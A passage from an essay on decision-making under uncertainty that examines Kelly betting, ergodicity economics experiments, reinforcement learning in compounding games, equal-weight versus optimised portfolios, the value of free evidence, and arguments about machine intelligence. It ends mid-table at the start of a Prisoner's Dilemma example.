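Growth maximisers also have reason to care about the length of the game. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the log strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead when risks are large, as they are in many business ventures, though a moderate number of plays is enough when risks are low. A gambler with a deadline may need a different strategy. If she must have 1.25 times her money after a single toss of Peters's coin, she has to stake at least half of it, which is more than the quarter that the Kelly strategy prescribes.

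Arcos and colleagues study gamblers who want to reach a target return after a finite number of bets. A higher target means a lower chance of success, and each trade-off between the two has its own best strategy. These strategies are mathematically equivalent to those that maximise expected utility for people with different degrees of risk aversion, including people with logarithmic utility, for whom Kelly's rule is best. Kelly's rule therefore fits within expected-utility theory and suits one attitude to risk among many.

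Doctor and colleagues use an extreme case to show how badly the growth rate can serve someone with only a few rounds to play. You have 10,000 dollars and must choose between two processes that run for three rounds:

- Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 in every round, for certain.
- Process B multiplies your wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000.

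Process A leaves you with a thousandth of a cent, while Process B has a probability above 0.999 of leaving you with 10 million dollars. But A has the higher growth rate on a logarithmic scale, because it loses 3 powers of ten a round, while B loses about 19 on average.

Peters published a *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* in the same journal in 2020, and he and Adamou now state a criterion that explicitly requires the agent to wait long enough. Here she would have to wait about 7,000 rounds before A was more likely than not to be ahead, and by then A would have reduced her fortune tenfold more than 20,000 times. The criterion is correct about the long run, but it is irrelevant to someone with only three rounds to play. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, since an expected-utility maximiser who used it would choose A as well. Logarithmic utility treats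 each tenfold reduction as an equally serious loss, even when the sum is already worthless. If a cent is the smallest amount anyone can have, B is clearly better even with logarithmic utility.

Kelly's rule can lead to alarming stakes in less exotic cases too. If a bet doubles your stake with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses it, under the rule you bet 98 per cent of your wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, counts such large bets among the strategy's bad properties. He also lists good properties, including that it maximises median wealth and reaches large goals in the least time. He regards Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but doesn't think they should stop investors from using the strategy. An investor who wants those good properties has a good reason to follow Kelly, even if she doesn't believe that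 everyone else should.

### Spending, testing and taste

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, argues that Peters's programme makes too few testable predictions to count as science. He begins with a case in which it does make one. An investor divides her wealth between shares and a safe asset. If the shares return μ on average with volatility σ, and the safe asset returns r, the share of wealth to hold in shares is

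(μ − r)/σ² to maximise growth, and (μ − r)/(γσ²) to maximise expected utility,

where γ measures her aversion to risk and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20 per cent. The growth maximiser should hold 125 per cent of her wealth in shares, borrowing the extra quarter, while an investor with γ = 4 should hold about 31 per cent. The number of years she invests for appears in neither formula.

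Toda then asks how the programme applies to someone who earns, invests and spends over three stages of life. Expected-utility theory can turn assumptions about her income, returns and preferences into a plan for spending in each stage. A person who cared only about the growth of her wealth would spend nothing at any stage, because any money she spent would stop growing. Doctor and colleagues make the related point that people want to avoid bad years and to have more to spend while raising children.

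Toda's evidence supports the complaint that ergodicity economics covers few of the decisions economists study. This is a serious limitation, but the theory is still falsifiable. One test is whether investors follow Toda's own share formula. Another is whether apparent utility functions change with the dynamics of wealth, as Peters and Adamou predict. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in the laboratory in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*.

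In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) criticise the justification for ergodicity economics, which they describe as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical argument behind it. They also argue that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected-utility theory, and that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology.

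Eleven researchers, including Peters and Adamou, responded to Ford and Kay in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They took Ford and Kay to be saying that the theory applies only once time has removed all measurable uncertainty, where its results would be trivial and the same as those of a version of expected utility. They replied that uncertainty is still large where their model operates, and that its predictions differ from those of expected-utility theory. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, said that the eleven had misread them and had not answered their criticism.

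Whether the two theories are compatible depends on whether utility is applied to each round or to final wealth. In Peters's original game, the growth maximiser chooses exactly as an agent with logarithmic utility would. In the additive game, she chooses as if her utility were proportional to money. No agent with one fixed utility function of wealth matches her in both. But an expected-utility maximiser who knows that more tosses will follow can also treat the same first toss differently in the two games, because the probabilities of her final wealth differ between them. Doctor and colleagues stress this point and say that the theory should be applied to the wealth a person finally receives, not to each round separately.

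The coin example supports Hulme and colleagues on how much uncertainty remains. After 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time has about a 31 per cent chance of being poorer than when she started. If she stakes an eighth, that chance falls to about 18 per cent, but equal numbers of heads and tails would leave her with 1.59 times her starting wealth instead of 1.86 times. Neither stake is nearly certain to beat the other by then, so wanting to end up richer isn't enough to decide between them. She has to consult her own attitude to risk, as Ford and Kay contend.

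## Do people and learning algorithms maximise growth or expected value?

An experiment can show whether a person's attitude to risk stays fixed or changes with the way her wealth grows, but the same people must play both a multiplicative game and an additive one. Growth maximisers and people with logarithmic utility choose alike in a multiplicative game, as Collins points out in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*. In an additive game, a growth maximiser should stop being cautious. Skjold and colleagues cite a compounding game run by Haghani and Dewey, whose players staked about 15 per cent of their money on average when 20 per cent would have maximised growth. That result fits both growth maximisation and logarithmic utility.

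### The Copenhagen experiments

Skjold and colleagues analysed the choices of 58 adults in Copenhagen, none of them trained in finance or a quantitative subject. Each played an additive session and a multiplicative one, in random order. Participants started each session with 1,000 points and watched nine abstract images change their wealth. Each image added or removed a fixed number of points in the additive session, and multiplied wealth by a fixed factor in the multiplicative one. Participants then made 160 choices between two pairs of images, with 2.2 seconds for each choice, and a coin toss decided which image in the chosen pair took effect. The screen showed their wealth throughout. Each participant earned 500 kroner (about 75 dollars) for their time, plus winnings that depended on their final points. Winnings averaged another 500 kroner and could reach 5,000.

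The researchers left out choices in which one pair was plainly better. Each remaining choice was between a wide pair and a narrow one, as in this example from the multiplicative session.

| Pair of images | Average factor | Combined factor if each image comes up once |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.427 and × 2.164 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| × 1.006 and × 1.184 | 1.10 | 1.19 |

Someone who maximises expected points takes the wide pair, and a growth maximiser takes the narrow one.

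Skjold and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a family of utility functions in which one number, η, measures aversion to risk. Utility is proportional to wealth when η is 0, to its square root when η is ½, and to its logarithm when η is 1. Growth maximisation predicts that everyone will have an η of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative session. The rival model allows η to differ between people but not between sessions. The researchers registered these predictions and their main analyses before collecting the data.

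The most probable group value of η was 0.10 in the additive session (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative one (0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session, and the average increase was nearly six times the standard deviation of the individual increases. That ratio probably overstates how alike people are, because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's. People who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

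The study repeated and improved on an experiment by Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. The earlier experiment had only 18 participants, but each made 312 choices in a brain scanner on each of two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 kroner and could take home up to 4,000 over the two days. They didn't see the results of their choices, and the experimenters applied only ten of each day's chosen gambles to their money.

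Meder and colleagues compared growth maximisation with two alternatives, a model with a single fixed η and a version of prospect theory that treats gains and losses separately. Growth maximisation fitted most participants best. On average, η rose by 1.001 from the additive day to the multiplicative day, almost exactly the predicted rise of 1.

A simpler analysis gave a weaker result. Linear and logarithmic utility implied different choices in 25 of the 312 cases. On the multiplicative day, participants made the logarithmic choice 72 per cent of the time, as predicted. On the additive day, they were predicted to make mostly the linear choice, but they still made the logarithmic one 49 per cent of the time. The evidence that dynamics changed behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that people became indifferent to risk in the additive game.

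### Choosing against the clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, counted cautious choices instead of fitting utility functions. They recruited 100 economics students in Brussels and kept the 81 who passed easy check questions. Each student made 80 choices online, including ten checks, with the numbers shown. Students started with 1,000 imaginary euros, and the six with the highest final totals won cash prizes.

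The two bets in each choice had the same expected value, but one had a narrower spread. In the multiplicative game, the narrower bet also gives faster growth, while in the additive game both bets give the same growth. Randomly chosen students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, though nothing happened if they were slow. Their median time for the whole task was 579 seconds, compared with 694 for the others. The clock made no detectable difference to students' choices in the additive game. In the multiplicative game, students with a clock chose the narrower bet more often (P = 7 × 10⁻⁵).

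Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuition favours growth. Their design can't establish this, because any risk-averse expected-utility maximiser also prefers the narrower of two bets with equal averages. They compared students with and without a clock within each game. They didn't test whether the same students became more cautious when the game changed, which the Copenhagen experiments measured. The P-value is probably also too small, because the analysis pooled the bets without allowing for consistent differences in caution between students.

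### What else could produce the shift

The Copenhagen results are strong evidence against one expected-utility model, in which a person applies a fixed utility function to her points in each round as if no more rounds would follow. An early version of Meder's study used this model, and Doctor and colleagues raised their objection about final wealth against it.

The objection matters a great deal in the additive session. Suppose a participant with logarithmic utility has 1,000 points and must choose between two pairs of images:

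- The wide pair adds 440.5 points or removes 407.
- The narrow pair adds 309.5 points or removes 305.5.

If she considers only her present 1,000 points, she takes the narrow pair. If she expects later rounds to bring her to about 5,000 points whatever happens now, the same gains and losses are small compared with her final total, and she takes the wide pair. In the multiplicative session, an image that halves her points also halves her final total, so she still chooses by logarithms. The same utility function for final points could therefore look like an η near 0 in the additive session and near 1 in the multiplicative one.

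This explanation assumes that she ignores her savings. If she counted them, a prize of about 75 dollars would be too small for logarithmic utility to make her noticeably cautious in either session. But the growth explanation also has to assume that the points are separate from her other wealth, and Meder and colleagues limit their claims to wealth within the game.

Doctor and colleagues raised other problems with the early design. Multiplying is harder than adding, so participants may have found the multiplicative gambles more ambiguous and therefore avoided the wide ones. The version of prospect theory that Meder and colleagues tested also left out probability weighting, which can make people cautious even when every probability is one half.

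The limits on payment could also have affected participants' choices. For example, a gamble that doubles or halves 1,000 kroner with equal probability, ten times in a row, has an expected result of about 9,300 kroner. If the experimenters pay no more than 2,000, the most that Meder's participants could earn in a day, the expected payment falls to about 1,060. A participant who knew of the limit would have had much less reason to take gambles with widely spread outcomes, even if she cared only about expected money.

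Skjold and colleagues addressed part of this criticism by showing participants their wealth, making every choice count and removing the limits on the sequences from which they learned. The shift in η remained, so hidden wealth and selective learning sequences are unlikely to explain it. The objection about final wealth still applies to the new experiment.

Participants may also have learned a rule that involves no utility function for wealth. With 2.2 seconds to choose, a participant might rank the nine images from memory, from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and take the pair with the higher total. In the multiplicative example, the wide pair scores 1 + 9 = 10 and the narrow pair scores 5 + 6 = 11, so the participant takes the narrow pair, as a growth maximiser would.

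This agreement extends beyond the example. Skjold and colleagues used 126 different choices in each session. In both sessions, adding ranks gives the same answer as maximising growth in 92 of them and a tie in the other 34, because the images were spaced fairly evenly, in points for the additive session and in logarithms for the multiplicative one. In Meder's experiment the spacing was exactly even, so the two rules coincide. Skjold and colleagues ruled out some simpler habits, such as repeating the kind of choice that had just paid off, but they did not test adding ranks.

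Different designs could separate these explanations. If the nine factors in a multiplicative session were evenly spaced from 0.4 to 2.0, a growth maximiser would still choose by logarithms, but someone who added ranks would appear indifferent to risk. Experimenters could also tell participants in an additive session that the next choice is their last. A participant with few points and a fixed logarithmic utility for her final total should then become more cautious, while a growth maximiser should choose as before.

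Ideally, independent teams would try this. Skjold and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments on risk-taking that controlled the dynamics, Meder's and Vanhoyweghen's. All five members of the 2026 team, and at least one author of each earlier experiment, also signed the 2023 reply to *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Skjold and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets, Meder's and their own pilot. Meder and colleagues mention one partial replication of their work, but it examined how well people learn the images, not how much risk they take. The 2026 team has published its data and code, so critics can at least test the rival explanations on the existing choices.

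### From what people do to what they should do

The predicted values of 0 and 1 could easily have turned out wrong, which weakens Toda's complaint about testability. The experiments also suggest that people without quantitative training can change how they handle risk within minutes. If this holds up, economists who estimate someone's risk aversion in one setting should be wary of using the figure in another.

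None of this shows that maximising growth is rational. When Skjold and colleagues call an η of 1 optimal in the multiplicative session, they mean that it makes wealth grow fastest over a long time. A participant who will soon exchange her points for cash and wants the highest expected payment has a reason to take the wide pair. Her reason isn't a bad one just because 58 other people leaned towards the narrow pair. Likewise, a survey showing that the Allais choices are common would not have refuted Savage.

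### Algorithms in the coin game

The designers of a learning algorithm choose its goal, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, usually to increase the expected total reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when rewards compound. In its main example, an agent starts with 100 units and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on Peters's coin. Maximising expected wealth requires staking everything, but in a simulation of ten agents that did so, all ten ended with almost nothing.

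Baumann and colleagues report results for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that learns from samples instead of calculating expected wealth exactly. These agents did better than the ones that staked everything, but they still ended with less than they started with, so they maximised neither expected wealth nor growth. One likely reason is that expected wealth in this game depends on extremely lucky runs, which an agent that practises on a limited number of games will seldom see.

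Another branch of the field maximises average reward per step over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues explain that this approach still leads to staking everything because, despite its resemblance to a time average, it takes an expectation over possible histories.

Their opening example is less convincing, because expected value already favours the safer choice over enough trips. A delivery robot earns 100 points a trip, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20. The direct route earns about 89 points a trip on average and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Averaging over a single trip is a mistake because it ignores that a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips. Over 23 trips or more, the safe route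 has the higher expected total. In the coin game, by contrast, expected wealth favours full stakes however long the game lasts.

Baumann and colleagues review three remedies, each of which improved results in the coin game.

- The first has the algorithm estimate how the size of its rewards varies with its accumulated return, and from this construct a transformation like Peters and Adamou's v. The agent then trains on changes in the transformed return. The method needs a record of returns over a whole run, and it ignores the possibility that the right transformation depends on the agent's situation and actions.
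- The second gives weight 1 − λ to the usual expected return and weight λ to long-run growth, which the algorithm estimates from a geometric mean over recent steps. In the coin game, the agent learned to win when λ was 1. Designers must choose λ and the number of steps, and so far the method works only when the agent has a fixed menu of separate actions.
- The third makes the agent face the same choice many times in one training episode, with the results multiplying. It requires the agent to learn how its situation changes over time, which is hard in complex environments.

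To illustrate the third remedy, suppose a safe action leaves wealth unchanged, while a risky one multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risk whenever p is below about 0.56, while one that maximises growth takes it only when p is below about 0.44. Repetition moves a learning agent's switching point towards 0.44, apparently because lucky runs become so rare in long episodes that the agent no longer encounters them. With unlimited practice, average final wealth would again favour the risky action whenever p was below about 0.56.

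Researchers have so far tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. There is also no agreed measure yet of how far standard test problems depart from ergodicity, so it's hard to say how often the difficulty arises outside games designed to show it.

Designers who use these remedies must still choose the agent's goal. In the coin game, training an agent on changes in the logarithm of its wealth amounts to giving it logarithmic utility. That suits someone who will run one agent for a long time and can't replace its losses. A company that pools the winnings of a thousand agents after every round may do better with agents that bet more.

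## Would more consistency, computing power or data remedy these failures?

More practice wouldn't have helped the agents that learned to play the coin game, because their failure came from the goal their designers had chosen. The cook, however, knew too little about her eggs, and Ann couldn't finish simulating Ben. Agents like these might do better with more data, faster computers or more consistent beliefs.

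### Consistent and wrong

Savage's own remedy was to look for contradictions, and a theorem supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and also gives a dry day 0.6. We can score her by squaring the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't) and adding the two squares. Her penalty is 0.52 whether or not it rains, but it would have been 0.50 either way if she had given each a probability of 0.5. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, there is a consistent set with a lower penalty in every state.

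But she may not choose that replacement. Suppose it rains nine days in ten.

| Rain | Dry day | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if dry | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

If she keeps her forecast for dry days and lowers the one for rain to 0.4, her forecasts become consistent but less accurate. Only forecasts of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to improve on her original pair, and the improvement is tiny. She would improve her accuracy far more by finding out how often it rains.

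Sometimes it is better to accept a contradiction than to remove it. General relativity and quantum theory conflict where they overlap, but each predicts very accurately in its own domain, so physicists use both while they look for a theory to replace them. Giving up one of them today would make a physicist more consistent but less able to make predictions.

### The cost of thinking

Checking beliefs for consistency also takes computation, and the amount can grow exponentially with the number of facts involved. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations. If an agent checks these one at a time, a computer a million times faster lets her add only about twenty more facts in the same time.

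A decision-maker can save effort by recording which facts depend directly on which others in a diagram called a Bayesian network. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling, for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. These results concern the worst cases. Exact calculation is fast when the diagram is shaped like a tree, so how much a better computer helps depends on the problem.

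In the 1970s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in her circumstances, and procedurally rational if she reached it by sensible deliberation. Every chess position has a move that is at least as good as any other, but in most positions nobody can work out which it is. A player with three minutes left can still search well or badly. Simon thought a theory of rational choice should study how people search as well as what they ought to find.

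Deciding how long to search takes thought too, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. This regress led Savage to drop the idea of treating calculation as an act. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way to avoid the regress, which they called bounded optimality. They ask which program, among all those a given machine can run, has the highest expected utility in a given environment, rather than which act does. The program itself needn't do this calculation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in resource-rational analysis, which holds that a mental shortcut may be the best use of limited time and attention.

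Suppose someone chooses between two jobs by imagining a few possible futures and taking the job that comes out better in most of them. The better job comes out ahead in each imagined future with probability 0.7. Choosing the better job adds 1 unit of utility, and imagining each future subtracts 0.03.

| Futures imagined | Chance of choosing the better job | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|---|
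| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.664 |

The decision-maker does best by imagining three futures. She still makes the wrong choice more than a fifth of the time, but thinking longer wouldn't improve her choices enough to justify the effort. She doesn't have to work out the best number before each decision, because she can form the habit of imagining three futures, or a teacher can recommend it.

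This is a good answer to the regress, and it keeps expected utility as the standard. But whoever evaluates the habit needs to know roughly how reliable imagined futures are and what kinds of decisions will come up. If some of those decisions involve possibilities that nobody has listed, the table for comparing habits is missing columns, just as the table for comparing acts was. More computing power can't supply those columns, nor can it implement ideals such as AIXI, which no program can compute.

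### When free evidence helps

Data at least come from outside the agent's own reasoning. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be better than one based on less. A horse may have one probability of winning given only the name of its jockey and another given everything known about the race, and on some theories of probability both are correct relative to their evidence. I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof in Savage's theory. If evidence is free, looking at it before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing without it, and strictly higher unless one act would be best whatever the evidence showed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes earlier versions of the argument by Frank Ramsey, by Savage himself and, in 1931, by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

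An example from *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows how the proof works. Urn X contains 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y contains 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from. You may accept a bet that wins 3 units if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

| | Marble from X | Marble from Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
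| Accept the bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

If you must choose before knowing which urn it is, you get the average of one row. Accepting is the better choice, with an expected value of 1. If you learn which urn it is first, you can choose the better entry in each column, which raises the expected value to 1.1. Good's general proof makes the same comparison for any number of acts and pieces of evidence. The average of the best entries in each column can't be lower than the highest row average.

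The theorem measures the gain by the agent's own probabilities, which can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose somebody has swapped the labels on the urns without telling you. If you bet without asking about the urn, you still win 1 unit a game on average. If you ask, you bet when black is unlikely and decline when it is likely, so you lose 0.1 a game on average. You expected the free information to add 0.1 a game, but it left you 1.1 worse off.

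The proof also requires a complete list of what you might learn. Suppose the marble turns out to come from urn Z, which nobody had mentioned. The table has no column for Z, so its averages were wrong from the start. You may still be glad to know about Z, but Good's theorem didn't give you a reason to look. If you suspect that your list is incomplete, you often have good reason to seek evidence, though you can't calculate its value in advance.

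Good's proof also assumes a single prior. With a set of priors, an agent who follows the maxmin rule may pay to avoid free information, as in the example with Ellsberg's urn. Bradley and Steele consider such payments irrational but don't want to give up imprecise beliefs. They favour a more permissive rule that excludes only dominated options. Under this rule an agent may pay to avoid free evidence, but she never has to. This improves on maxmin, but looking at the evidence is no longer always the recommended choice.

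### Equal shares against optimised ones

Financial markets offer a test of how much past data help in practice. An investor can divide her money equally among N assets, which requires no data. Or she can use Harry Markowitz's 1952 method, which finds the mix with the best balance between expected return and variance. For 25 assets, this method requires 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

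DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 such models, including several designed to allow for errors in the estimates, on seven sets of market data. In the main test, they estimated everything from the previous 120 months, recorded how the resulting portfolio did the next month, and repeated this for each following month. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division.

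One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation. The monthly figures below, for Markowitz's basic method, come from *1/N* (2006), a draft of the paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal.

| Data | Best mix in hindsight | Markowitz's method, on later returns | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
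| National stock markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four other portfolios | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

The first column shows that better mixes than equal shares existed, but the investor couldn't identify them from ten years of returns. DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with two nearly identical assets. Each returns 8 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, she would put 635 per cent of her wealth into it under Markowitz's method and finance this by selling the second short. Her true expected return is still 8 per cent, but her volatility rises to about 26 per cent.

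They also calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, get almost the same figures from a formula, assuming that equal division achieves 85 per cent of the highest possible Sharpe ratio. If it achieved only half the maximum, the formula would give only about 430 months for 25 assets. Yuan and Zhou also show that equal division approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

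The main criticism, made by Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) in *In Defense of Optimization*, is that equal division wins only because the forecasts behind the optimised portfolios rely on short runs of recent returns. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, repeats one of their examples. In February 2009, the average return on large American shares over the previous five years was −5.66 per cent, while bonds had returned about 3 per cent. No sensible investor who expected this to continue would have held shares. *In Defense of Optimization* found that optimised portfolios did better with longer samples, or even with rough but plausible guesses. The case for equal division implies only that ten years of returns, used in this way, did more harm than good. Kritzman, Page and Turkington go too far in a 2025 restatement when they say it implies that all information about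 returns and risks is worthless.

Later results are mixed. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 tests with data up to 2023. Again no method won on every dataset, but more methods beat equal division than in 2009. After trading costs, Markowitz's basic method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal division in one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 in another. *Horses for Courses* (Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, 2020) found that Markowitz's method is better for dividing money among broad classes of assets, and equal division is better for choosing shares within a class. Collins also cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues, which found that most of the reported improvements on equal division disappear after correcting for researchers trying many methods and publishing the successes. Collins now thinks he should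 stop repeating the popular claim that optimisation needs 500 years of data.

### Bias and variance

A simple rule can win because an estimate can be wrong in two ways. Its bias is how far it would miss on average if we could repeat the exercise many times with new data, and its variance is how much it would jump around between repetitions. The expected squared error is

bias² + variance.

Suppose an investor estimates a fund's average yearly return by using the average for all funds, and this is off by 2 percentage points. Her estimate has a squared error of 4 and no variance. She could instead use the fund's own record. If its yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average over n years has no bias but a variance of 400/n. After 25 years the variance is 16, four times the squared error of the first estimate. The fund's record becomes more accurate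 on average only after 100 years. Daily figures would hardly help, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the starting and ending prices.

If the fund differed from the others by 5 points instead of 2, its record would be the better guide after 16 years. Simple rules therefore lose their advantage when the options differ a lot, the data are plentiful or less noisy, or there are few quantities to estimate. DeMiguel and his co-authors found similar conditions in their simulations.

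Combining the two methods can beat either one alone. After 25 years, an estimate that weights the fund's record by 0.2 and the common average by 0.8 has an expected squared error of 3.2. But the investor has to know roughly how much funds differ to choose the weights. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing equal division with optimised portfolios works when there are few assets compared with the months of data, and fails when there are many.

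Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* that calling a response "optimal" can be counterproductive in problems such as designing a flight control system, where the designer can't foresee every condition the system will meet. A manufacturer working out which tin can uses the least metal doesn't face this difficulty. Their argument is a fair warning about Markowitz's method, which is optimal only if its inputs are right. It doesn't count against expected utility itself, because Samuelson proved in 1967 that a risk-averse investor whose beliefs treat all assets alike maximises expected utility by dividing her money equally. An investor who divides equally can therefore be maximising expected utility while giving recent returns no weight, whereas a user of Markowitz's basic method gives them too much.

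### Does non-ergodicity put a limit on machines?

A hundred years of returns are useful only if the average stays the same throughout. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) deny that living things and their surroundings are stable in this way. They conclude that no machine will ever match human general intelligence, however much data it has.

Landgrebe and Smith start from how learning programs are trained, which is by searching for the model with the smallest average error on past cases. This average is a reliable guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same probability distribution. But people and their environments are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. According to Landgrebe and Smith, such systems are non-ergodic, so what we observe along one history depends on where it began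 and what has happened since. They infer that the cases a program handles in use will always differ from those it was trained on, and that its past success does not guarantee future success.

This inference is the weakest step, because a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, and someone draws one coin and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic, because the share of heads in any long history is 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over all histories is 0.5. Yet after only three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads. Peters's coin, which Landgrebe and Smith use as an example, is also easy to learn, since the chances and the multipliers are the same in every round. Tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, are ergodic, and nobody can predict them.

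Landgrebe and Smith say that Peters's example doesn't carry over to complex systems, because these lack recurrent patterns. If so, the limit on prediction comes from the lack of patterns, and they would have to show how few patterns there are. The bag of coins supports a weaker version of their argument. A program trained only on tosses of a coin that favours heads will predict badly if someone swaps it for one that favours tails, even if the training included a million more tosses of the first coin.

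The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean the program will fail. Suppose it gets 2 per cent of familiar cases wrong, and 5 per cent of future cases are completely new. Even if it gets all the new ones wrong, its error rate rises only to 6.9 per cent. To show that the program will fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show how much the future differs from the past, and they establish at most that it differs.

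Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines already have general abilities. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, as well as signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. On a newer test that includes private code, leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, against over 70 per cent on the old one, though the new tasks were also harder. This is good evidence that the old scores were inflated. But a program that could only repeat its training data should have solved almost none of the private problems. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, and that models continue to improve on tests designed to prevent such leaks.

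### Predicting or adapting

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", although nobody can model those processes mathematically. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without predicting all of it. They answer that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't show that a machine needs such a copy to respond as well as a brain does.

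Some simple machines adapt without predicting. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off, without forecasting the weather. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an engineer understood this task in advance.

A method from computer science is more general. Each day an agent asks ten advisers a yes-or-no question and follows one of them, picked at random in proportion to weights she has given them. She then reduces the weights of those who turn out to be wrong. If she reduces them at a suitable rate, she can expect to make at most about 34 more mistakes than the best adviser over 1,000 days, and at most about 107 more over 10,000 days. These limits hold however the answers are generated, even if they come from a non-ergodic process or from an opponent who knows her method but can't foresee her random picks.

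A learner can have a guarantee about her performance even if the data don't come from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee is only relative to how well her advisers do. If all of them are wrong about a new situation, she will be wrong too, and if the best adviser changes every few days, she won't have time to find out who it is.

To adapt, an agent must also be able to notice its mistakes and survive them. An investor who has split her money equally among 25 companies can reconsider after one fails. A gambler who stakes everything and loses has no money left to act on what she learns. A patient whose new medicine causes permanent damage ten years later finds out too late, so she would have needed to think of that possibility before taking it.

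## Would it help if everyone were more rational?

Two people can each choose sensibly and still get a bad result. More data or a faster computer can help someone who knows too little, but neither helps here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Ben each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing what the other does. Gaifman uses these utilities, with Ann's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
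|---|---|---|
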